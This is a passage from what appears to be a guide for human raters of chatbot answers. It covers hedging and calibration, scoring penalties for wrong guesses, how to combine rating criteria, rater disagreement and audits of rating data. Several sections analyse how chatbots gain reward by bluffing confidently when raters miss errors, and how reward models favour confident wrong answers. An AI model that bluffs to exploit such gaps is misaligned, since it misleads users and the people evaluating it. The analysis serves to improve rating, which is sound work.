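|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| None of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Among answers that included a phrase indicating a level of confidence, those with more confident phrases were more often correct. But the Qwen model used no such phrases in 67 per cent of its answers, and the Llama model used none in 29 per cent.

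Readers also disagree about how much confidence the same words express. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples in which five annotators rated the confidence of a sentence from 0 to 100. Their ratings ran from 45 to 65 for "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", from 70 to 85 for a plain statement about where two people first met, and from 85 to 95 for a sentence starting with "I'm positive". So a plain statement sounds fairly confident even when its author hasn't mentioned confidence.

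### What one answer can show

Raters cannot judge calibration from a single answer, because calibration compares a chatbot's stated confidence with how often it is correct over many answers. A well-calibrated chatbot that says it is 70 per cent sure should be wrong three times in ten, so one wrong answer does not show poor calibration. Raters can still judge whether the answer is correct and whether the confidence suits the evidence for it.

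*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, proposes an order in which a fair grader should rank four kinds of answer, allowing ties:

1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

Raters can use the same order, but they should be careful with correct answers that contain a hedge (wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I think" or "possibly"). If a well-calibrated chatbot says it is 70 per cent sure, about seven in ten of those answers will be right. A rater who marks down those seven for needless doubt penalises good calibration. Raters should lower the mark for a hedge only if the evidence justified a flat statement, as it does for simple arithmetic. If historians disagree about a date, the answer should mention the disagreement even when its date matches the rater's answer key.

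A rating project can still measure calibration by pooling its records into a table like the ones above. To do this, it needs raters to record separately how sure each answer sounds and whether it is correct.

### Useful hedges and blanket disclaimers

Suppose a user asks how long a passport renewal will take. One chatbot replies, "About three weeks, but my information may be out of date, so check the passport office's current estimate before you book a flight." Another replies, "About three weeks. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please verify important information." From the first reply, the user learns which claim is doubtful, why, and how to check it. The second ends with a generic disclaimer, which is usually padding. Raters can quickly recognise this kind of disclaimer because it would fit under any answer.

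*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) turns this distinction into a five-point scale for medical answers. An answer that only tells the user to consult a doctor scores 2. One that gives the source of the uncertainty, such as the need for a chest X-ray to rule out a condition, scores 3. To score 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, explain what the doubt depends on and, where relevant, suggest a proportionate next step. The proposed levels would need adapting for everyday questions, where a full account of the uncertainty could easily be longer than the answer.

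A specific hedge can also be wrong. In one experiment, discussed below, a chatbot calculated the acceleration of a two-kilogram block and then warned that there might be "disagreement in the math world". There is no such disagreement, so the warning would give users a false reason to doubt the answer, whether or not the calculation was correct.

Current models often fail to hedge when hedging would help most. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models responded to about a third of the incomplete questions by asking for clarification or declining to answer. They answered the rest, and 52 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39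 per cent for the full questions. Only 5.7 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

Across both versions, 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent. A rater should therefore treat a hedge as a reason to check an answer, but shouldn't skip checking just because there is no hedge. The researchers told the models to answer concisely and turned their reasoning off or down, which may have made hedges rarer than in ordinary use.

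### The trivia game

The best-known study of how people respond to a chatbot's confidence is now mostly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families and asked them to explain their reasoning, say how certain they were, or both. The models used emphatic wording in 20 per cent of their answers and hedged in 14 per cent. The emphatic answers were right only 53 per cent of the time and the hedged ones 32 per cent, when guessing would give 25 per cent.

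The researchers then built a trivia game around an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Players saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, so that few would know the answers. For each question, they could rely on Marvin or say they would look up the answer later.

In the first version, 25 players saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and could not win points. They relied on Marvin nearly 90 per cent of the time both when the opening was emphatic and when it gave no sign of confidence. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

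Later versions showed complete answers over 50 rounds, told players after each round how they had done, and awarded points:

| Player's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on Marvin | +1 | −1 |
| Look up the answer | 0 | 0 |

Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with zero. A player who always looked things up would also finish with zero. To do better, players had to judge from Marvin's wording when to rely on an answer. Each of three new groups of 25 players used a different version of Marvin.

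The calibrated Marvin was emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. Players made the correct choice 97 per cent of the time, and after about 20 rounds they relied on nearly every emphatic answer and almost no hedged ones. The overconfident Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated after that. Players made the correct choice in 76 per cent of the miscalibrated rounds and in only 86 per cent of the later ones, so five errors damaged their judgment for the rest of the game. The underconfident Marvin instead hedged five correct answers. His players did worse at first, at 66 per cent, but later reached 98 per cent.

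The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players to remove people who weren't trying, and this probably raised these percentages. All the players lived in the United States. They received immediate feedback, whereas people who rate or use chatbots seldom find out so quickly whether an answer was right and may never learn which phrases to trust.

### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues also looked for where the models' overconfidence came from. The early GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models used more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF and more emphatic phrases afterwards. This suggested that the human ratings used in RLHF were the source, so the researchers examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model, including Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and two collections from OpenAI.

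| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Emphatic phrases | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Emphatic phrases were slightly less common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, plain answers won about 9 per cent more often than emphatic ones. Hedged answers won 8 per cent less often than emphatic ones and 9 per cent less often than plain ones. The researchers concluded that the raters were biased against hedges but not in favour of emphatic certainty.

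The differences are small, and the comparison did not account for whether the answers were right. Raters may have had good reason to reject hedged answers if those answers were worse. One of the four datasets is also labelled synthetic, so its preferences may not come from people. But plain answers were preferred throughout, and Marvin's players had treated plain wording as a sign of confidence. A chatbot trained on such ratings can therefore sound confident without claiming certainty, by leaving out expressions of doubt.

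The reward model's scores showed the same preference more strongly. For questions about capitals, plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings contained no answer, so the scores can't reflect accuracy.

Later research found that reward models also penalise hedging, though it is less clear whether they reward emphatic wording. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites work that found a bias towards highly certain answers. In *One Bias After Another*, every reward model tested scored direct wrong answers higher than wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

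### What people infer from an explanation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities help predict whether an answer is right, but users see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measures how much of this information fails to reach users.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most had no expertise in the topics, and they couldn't look anything up for the trivia questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

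The researchers then paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right answer had received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs, but the participants' estimates were higher for it in only 59 to 60 per cent. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

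In a second experiment, the researchers varied both the wording and the length of the explanations. Participants became more confident as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence without improving judgment, as mentioned in the discussion of length. Participants picked the right answer in 54 per cent of pairs after long explanations and in 57 per cent with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. A rater who feels more convinced after reading a long explanation should ask whether any of it can be checked.

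When the researchers kept only the estimates for explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a non-expert what the right one is.

### A penalty for wrong guesses

Ordinary exam marking gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a student with even a slight chance of being right should guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that chatbots keep making things up partly because developers test them in the same way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a fair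 answer with some made-up facts gets 5 or 6, while "I don't know" could get only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user solve the problem.

They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and scoring as follows:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −t / (1 − t) |

If a chatbot has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t). This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the 2026 version gives 3.) A chatbot that is 60 per cent sure can then expect

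0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and should say that it doesn't know. At 75 per cent it would break even, and at 90 per cent it could expect 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9.

The choice of penalty can change which model looks better. In the 2026 paper, two small OpenAI models answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with prompts that mentioned no penalty. The last three columns show their results scored under the rule.

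| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues also told four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how the scoring worked. The models declined more questions as the penalties rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Newer models have since replaced these, so the experiment is more useful as a way to test for overconfidence than as a description of today's chatbots.

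The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.61, because the model also withheld some right answers. When each wrong answer lost a point, a penalty the models still weren't told about, the change raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change, even though it reduced the number of false answers.

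The rule gives human raters a number, which a project can set according to the stakes, in place of a vague instruction to "penalise overconfidence". A threshold of 0.5 might suit a pub quiz, while a question about a medicine dose needs one much closer to 1. The rule doesn't cover hedged answers such as "probably 1932", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting every response into right, wrong or declined is a simplification. Training can use finer measures. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for example, combines a reward for correctness with one for calibration.

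### When raters miss the bluff

A penalty works only if the grader notices the error. A simple illustration, with invented scores, shows how much depends on this. Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the answer and bluffs, and the bluff is right half the time. It scores 1 if the answer is right, 1 if it is wrong and the rater doesn't notice, and −1 if the rater catches the error. If raters catch a share d of errors, the expected score is

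0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × [(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1)] = 1 − d

Suppose a confident wrong answer scores 1 if the rater misses the error and 0 if the rater catches it, while an honest hedge scores 0.5. Bluffing then scores higher on average whenever raters catch fewer than half of the errors. If raters dislike hedges and give them only 0.2, bluffing scores higher until raters catch 80 per cent of the errors.

The single annotators in Cecil and Freedman's medical study caught about a fifth of the confirmed errors. At that rate, a bluff in this illustration would score 0.8, well above the honest hedge. Missed errors also weaken the threshold rule. Take the chatbot that is 60 per cent sure and faces a penalty of 3, and again let an unnoticed error score 1. Its expected score is now

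0.6 + 0.4 × [(1 − d) − 3d] = 1 − 1.6d

which stays above zero until raters catch 62.5 per cent of errors. If they catch a fifth, the expected score is 0.68 instead of −0.6. Raising the penalty would help, but it would have to rise a long way to make up for careless checking. The same problem affects automatic grading, because LLM judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

Ordinary users are poor at catching errors by reading alone. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who used generative AI one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or start the drug at five times the correct dose. Participants had to look at the conversation for at least 30 seconds. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the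 accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63.

Many of the answers also carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase in the text. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who reported fewer errors in assertive answers, may also have mistaken confidence for accuracy.

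Participants cared about accuracy once they knew whether an answer was correct. Before they learned this, their trust in right and wrong answers differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Afterwards, the difference was almost two standard deviations, and the signs of confidence no longer had a clear effect. This supports the view that raters reward confident errors mainly because they don't notice them.

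### Whether informed raters reward hedges

There is little direct evidence on whether raters reward well-placed uncertainty when they have expertise or clear instructions. The closest experiment, in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), tested whether people accept what an AI partner tells them. The researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of these errors fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed.

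Hedges based on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty were less helpful. Only 69 per cent of them marked errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57 to 41 per cent, which could be due to chance, and acceptance of the correct turns they marked fell from 87 to 49 per cent. People seem to have trusted the hedges whether or not the answer was wrong, so a misplaced hedge can lead a user to reject a correct answer.

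A hedge may help people accept fewer errors without making them rate the answer higher. Someone may sensibly ignore a doubtful answer and still prefer the chatbot that sounded sure, as Li and colleagues' Arena voters did when they disfavored answers that admitted a limit. A rating project could test this on its own raters with three versions of each answer: one that hedges the doubtful claim, one that hedges a well-established claim, and one with no hedge. One group would compare them without guidance, a second would have written instructions on hedging, and a third would have both the instructions and the correct facts. If only the third group preferred the answer that hedged the doubtful claim, the project should spend its money on fact-checking rather than longer instructions.

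## Combining the criteria into one verdict

A rater who has judged an answer's accuracy, length, task fit, tone and confidence still has to decide how good it is overall, or which of two answers is better. This is hard when the criteria conflict, for instance when only the more long-winded of two answers is correct. Suppose a user asks, "Which planets in the Solar System have no moons, and how many are there?"

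| Answer | Text | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Two, Mercury and Venus." | None |
| B | The same answer inside 120 words of padding | Padding |
| C | "There are three." | Wrong number, no names |
| D | "I could be mistaken, but it might possibly be two, perhaps Mercury and Venus." | Needless hedges |

A is the best answer. The order of the other three depends on how much each fault matters. A rating project can decide that in advance or leave it to its raters.

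### One choice, separate scores or a rubric

The quickest method is to ask raters for one overall choice and let them weigh the faults themselves. But if a rater chooses C over B, the record doesn't show why. The rater may have believed C's claim that there are three such planets, or may have known it was false but found B's padding too irritating.

Separate scores preserve more of a rater's reasoning. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked raters for separate scores and an overall choice, and had them tick boxes for specific faults. C would get ticks for incorrect information and missing key information. The form has no box for misplaced doubt, so a rater could record D's hedges only as awkward phrasing or irrelevant content, and might not record them at all.

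With a rubric, the project decides before rating starts what to check and how much each check is worth. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of health advice, works this way. Physicians wrote separate checks for each of 5,000 conversations and gave every check a value between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the highest total available. A rubric of this kind for the planets question might look like this:

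| Check | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number as two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Names Mercury and Venus | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives a wrong number | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Contains padding | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Casts doubt on a settled fact | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total out of 10 | | 10 | 9 | −5 | 8 |

B scores higher than D only because whoever wrote this rubric judged needless doubt to be worse than padding. Subtracting points for a wrong number serves the same purpose as Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong guesses. Without that deduction, C would score the same as "I don't know".

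### Fixed weights and strict priority

A rubric adds up fixed weights, so enough small faults can outweigh a large one. If a response loses 2 points for a wrong number and 0.5 for each smaller fault, such as padding, stiffness or poor formatting, then a correct response with five small faults ranks below one whose only fault is a wrong number, though most users would prefer the correct one.

A strict order of priority avoids this. The rater compares accuracy first and considers other criteria only if the answers are equally accurate, so C loses to every correct answer, even a tedious one. But trivial errors then count for too much. If B's padding slightly misstated the diameter of Venus, B would lose to D and to any other error-free answer, even one the user could hardly follow.

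Priority rules work better if raters compare the consequences of errors instead of counting them. The HelpSteer3 guidelines illustrate this with the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets both details right. Raters should prefer the first answer, despite its two errors, because it correctly tells the user who won.

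### Ties and pairs of bad answers

Raters also need to know what to do when neither answer deserves to win. If C were compared with "There are four", a rater forced to choose would have to pick one. If the rater picked C, a reward model trained on that choice would learn to score "three" above "four".

HelpSteer3 raters could choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were too bad for the choice to matter. Wang and colleagues then removed every pair that even one rater had marked this way. This keeps meaningless preferences out of the data, but it also removes the evidence that both models failed. A project that drops such pairs should at least count them.

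Raters could not mark two good answers as tied, and were told to choose the shorter one if both were equally good. Averaging several raters' choices still produced some ties, and the researchers left these pairs out when training their reward models.

### What published instructions put first

Developers have given different answers to the question of which criterion should win a conflict.

| Project | Rule for conflicts |
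|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training data | Helpfulness first |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception |
| Llama 2 | Separate judgments of helpfulness and safety |
| HelpSteer2 | An overall helpfulness score for each answer |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Overall helpfulness, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity |

Under the exception in the InstructGPT evaluation, raters were to choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. An answer that explained well why Mercury and Venus have no moons could beat A even if it gave a slightly wrong diameter. Ouyang and colleagues describe truthfulness and harmlessness as what they really cared about, but they put helpfulness first in the training data because the alternative raised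 hard design questions, such as when a model should refuse.

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta collected preferences for helpfulness and safety separately, so raters did not have to weigh one against the other. It then trained a reward model on each set of preferences. Llama 2's training used the safety score if the prompt was risky or the answer's safety score was too low, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A project could treat accuracy the same way, letting a serious error decide the verdict and weighing smaller faults against each other.

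The HelpSteer3 order is less strict than it looks, because the overall score, which comes first, already takes the other criteria into account. The guidelines are more definite about how strong a preference should be. Under them, an entirely correct answer is "much better" than one with a major mistake, so B should beat C by the widest margin available. A should beat B by less, because both are correct and differ only in clarity.

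OpenAI has recently moved away from detailed rules on style. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, and raters' instructions can draw on such a document. An earlier version had sections on a warm default tone and on formatting, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the October 2026 version drops most of the style rules. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

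Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Instructions for raters can have the same weakness. Raters learn little from comparing A with C, because A is better in every way that matters. To compare B with C or D, they have to learn how the project weighs one fault against another.

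### How missed errors change the vote

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what happens when raters have sensible priorities but miss errors. Suppose raters deduct 2 points for a wrong number if they notice it, and 0.5 for padding. B then scores −0.5. C scores −2 from raters who notice the error and 0 from those who miss it.

Error seen: P(B preferred to C) = sigmoid(−0.5 + 2) = sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82

Error missed: P(B preferred to C) = sigmoid(−0.5 − 0) = sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.38

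B's share of the votes depends on how many raters see the error:

Half see it: 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.60

A quarter see it: 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.38 = 0.49

In the second case, most raters prefer the wrong answer, even though every rater considers a wrong number four times as bad as padding. This happens when fewer than about 28 per cent of raters notice the error. In Cecil and Freedman's medical study, individual annotators caught only about a fifth of confirmed errors.

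Stricter instructions would help less than better checking. Even if every rater who saw the error chose B, B's share would rise only from 49 to about 53 per cent, because the three-quarters who missed the error would vote as before. Doubling the share of raters who see the error would instead raise B's share to 60 per cent.

These figures leave out C's other fault. It doesn't name the planets, which raters can see without knowing any astronomy. If this lowers every rater's score for C by another 0.5 points, B wins 88 per cent of the votes from raters who see the factual error and 50 per cent from those who miss it. With a quarter of raters seeing the error, B now wins 60 per cent overall. Checking an answer against each part of the request can therefore help raters reach the right verdict even when they don't check the facts.

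### The halo effect

Separate scores are useful only if raters judge each criterion on its own. The halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgments of particular qualities, can prevent this. A rater annoyed by B's padding might score B lower than A for accuracy, although both contain the same fact. Hosking and colleagues suspected something similar when their raters found extra factual errors in answers that belonged to a different prompt.

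Zhang and colleagues cite a finding from HelpSteer2 that people's ratings of an answer's correctness almost perfectly match their ratings of its overall quality. Accuracy may largely determine how good people think an answer is, or people may form an overall opinion first and then give a matching correctness score. In the second case, the correctness score adds almost no information.

A project can distinguish these explanations by including pairs like A and B, which differ in padding but not in accuracy. If raters give B a lower score for correctness, the padding has affected their judgment of the facts. The project can then have one group of raters judge only correctness and another judge only length.

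### Disagreement between raters

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, which was normal for such work. Researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues hand-coded disagreements from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, allowing each disagreement to have several causes. Length was a factor in 38 per cent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 per cent of those from HelpSteer2, formatting in 20 and 32 per cent, and errors in only 14 and 24 per cent. The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from differences in taste and perspective, and that developers are wrong to treat them as random noise.

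The planets example is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. If half of the raters see C's error, the vote splits 60 to 40, and two raters agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. The raters disagree mainly because some of them missed the error, but from the votes alone this looks like a difference in taste about length. Researchers who code the pair later could miss the error too. Before accepting a split as a matter of taste, a project should have someone check the facts in both answers.

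### Ways to improve the verdicts

Written reasons help show whether raters disagree because of taste or because some missed an error. HelpSteer3 raters justified each preference in 10 to 50 words. A reason such as "C gives the number without the waffle" would suggest that the rater hadn't checked the number.

In a calibration session, raters judge the same answers, compare their verdicts and discuss the differences until they apply the instructions in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues answered their contractors' questions in a shared chat room and revised confusing instructions. Without a common standard, raters may use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3, raters managed by Scale AI most often called one answer "better", while those managed by the company Translated gave weaker preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained raters differently, though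 Translated's raters may also have had easier prompts.

Test items are answers for which the people running the project already know the right verdict. They work best if careless raters are likely to get them wrong. Comparing B with C is a good test because a rater who doesn't check the number will probably choose C.

Using several raters helps only if enough of them notice the errors. If half see C's error, a majority vote of three picks B 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single rater. If only a quarter see it, the majority picks B 48 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single rater would. Sharing evidence before the vote helps more. Even when only a quarter of raters see the error, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58. If that rater's evidence convinces the others, the majority picks B 66 per cent of the time. A confident rater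 who is wrong could mislead the others, so raters should share sources as well as opinions.

Removing outliers can make the verdict less accurate. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely and averaged them. Suppose five raters compare B and C on their scale, which runs from −3 (B is much better) to 3 (C is much better). Two see the error in C and answer −3, while the other three miss it and answer 1, 1 and 2. The procedure would discard the two correct judgments and record C as slightly better. HelpSteer3 raters were encouraged to check facts with a search engine, which makes this less likely, but no one could tell from the final data when it had happened.

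The filtering also makes agreement look higher than it was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement in HelpSteer3 was 0.89 after filtering. Zhang and colleagues found 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2 using unfiltered judgments. Comparing agreement across datasets therefore requires knowing which judgments their creators removed.

A project can instead keep every judgment, but this isn't enough if the reward model can't represent disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard model on all of MultiPref's judgments instead of majority verdicts, its preferences became weaker overall, but they were still about as strong when raters were divided as when they agreed. The researchers then built models that predict a range of scores for each answer. These were better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a measure where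 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Reliability and cost

Detailed judgments take longer than overall ones. Finch, Finch and Choi measured the difference in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), using 400 conversations between students and four chatbots that predate ChatGPT. Paid raters judged the conversations by four methods. In one of these, ABC-Eval, raters answer yes-or-no questions about each of the chatbot's turns, such as whether it contradicts itself or gets a fact wrong.

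| Method | Median time per conversation |
|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 for the whole conversation | 2.8 minutes |
| Choice between two conversations | 4.4 minutes |
| Yes-or-no questions about each turn (ABC-Eval) | 15.2 minutes |
| Scores from 1 to 5 for each turn | 19.9 minutes |

Raters agreed more on most of the yes-or-no questions than on scores or choices, and the answers also showed more clearly how the chatbots differed. With equal numbers of conversations, the question about false facts showed a clear difference in all six pairs of chatbots. Overall quality did so in only one pair, whether raters scored whole conversations or chose between them. The question about common-sense errors separated only two pairs.

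Another problem with scoring whole conversations was that raters' separate scores for qualities such as relevance, consistency and informativeness overlapped heavily, so each added little information. A halo effect could explain the overlap, or the qualities may tend to occur together.

False facts poorly predicted how highly the students rated their own conversations. A developer who collected only overall ratings could therefore have missed the difference that ABC-Eval showed most clearly. Finch and colleagues recommend a single score for the whole conversation as a cheap measure of overall quality, plus yes-or-no questions about the specific strengths and weaknesses being studied.

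Rubrics like HealthBench's move much of the work from rating to preparation. Writing the checks took 262 physicians, but an LLM judge can then apply them to any number of new answers. However, a rubric covers only the faults its author expected. If an answer to the planets question correctly named Mercury and Venus but added that Venus is a star, it would still score 10 out of 10 on the rubric above. A project that uses rubrics should therefore also ask some raters for an overall verdict, and look closely at answers where that verdict and the rubric score disagree.

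## Measuring which features the ratings reward

Developers can use thousands of verdicts to find which features the winning answers tend to share, even though a single verdict doesn't show why a rater chose one answer over another. Before training or ranking chatbots on a set of ratings, they can estimate how strongly those ratings favour length, lists, refusals or any other feature a program can count. This requires only the answers and the verdicts, and it can reveal preferences that the raters never mentioned.

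### How to audit a set of ratings

The auditor first lists features, including some that the raters' instructions leave out. A program measures each feature in both answers and subtracts one figure from the other, so if answer A has 150 words and B has 100, the difference in length is 50. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation across the dataset puts words, headings and apologies on a common scale. A computer then finds the weights that make the raters' verdicts most probable:

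P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d is a difference and each w is its weight, while w₀ captures any tendency to choose the answer shown first. Li and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to Arena votes, and public rankings use similar terms to correct for style. If length has a weight of 0.4 and w₀ is zero, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, but matching it on every other feature in the formula, wins sigmoid(0.4), or 60 per cent, of comparisons.

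Features missing from the formula can distort the weights. Suppose raters ignore length and choose the more accurate answer 80 per cent of the time, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 70 per cent of pairs. The longer answer then wins

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

of comparisons. With length as the only feature, coded +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is, the regression gives it a weight of 0.49, although no rater cares about length. Adding accuracy to the formula would reduce the weight for length to zero. But a program can count words instantly, while accuracy needs someone to check the facts, so audits often omit it.

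The data must also contain enough variation, because a preference for a feature can't be measured from ratings if that feature never differs within a pair. If longer answers always have more headings, the regression can estimate the combined effect of length and headings but can't separate them. An auditor should therefore check how often each feature differs within a pair, and which features change together, before interpreting the weights.

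A feature's weight shows its association with winning, but the feature may not have caused the win. Longer answers win most votes in several datasets, yet when Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the length of answers while trying to keep the content the same, careful raters mostly chose the shorter version. An audit is a good way to choose which features to test in experiments like this.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

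Chen and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind on 29,347 PRISM answers. Because participants had scored the answers from 1 to 100, the researchers could predict the scores directly:

score = conversation constant + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + model effect + position effect + error

Each x is the amount of a feature in an answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt, in standard deviations. The model effect accounts for the general popularity of the model that wrote the answer. Seven of the twelve features were meant to measure qualities that participants had rated for importance in a survey, and the other five were not in the survey.

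| Feature | Matching quality in the survey | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | – | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | – | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Phrases introducing other viewpoints | Diversity | 0.65 |
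| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | – | 0.19 |
| Praise and validation | – | 0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | 0.05 |

The answers came from late-2023 models and had a median length of 57 words. A length cap cut off about 13 per cent of them mid-sentence. The weight for length therefore mostly reflects a preference for short answers over very short ones, and doesn't show that people would prefer 800 words to 500.

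The weights also varied with the type of request. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. A single weight for a whole dataset averages over these differences, so an auditor should repeat the calculation for each type of request.

The model and the answer's position explained about 20 per cent of the variation in scores within a conversation, and adding the twelve features raised this to about 26 per cent. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the weights predicted which one they preferred in only 54.8 per cent of pairs. The audit describes the group's tendencies but predicts individual judgements poorly.

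### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who considered a quality more important gave more weight to the matching feature. For example, they checked whether participants who put safety first rewarded caution phrases more than others did. Averaged over the seven qualities, participants whose priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher gave the matching feature only 0.09 points more weight, a difference that could be due to chance.

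Much of the problem was probably that most of the text measures were about as crude as the count of caution phrases. When the researchers used other participants' opinions of each model instead, the same increase in priority went with a rise of 0.93 points. As a check, they paired each priority with opinions about a different quality, and the average fell to −0.06.

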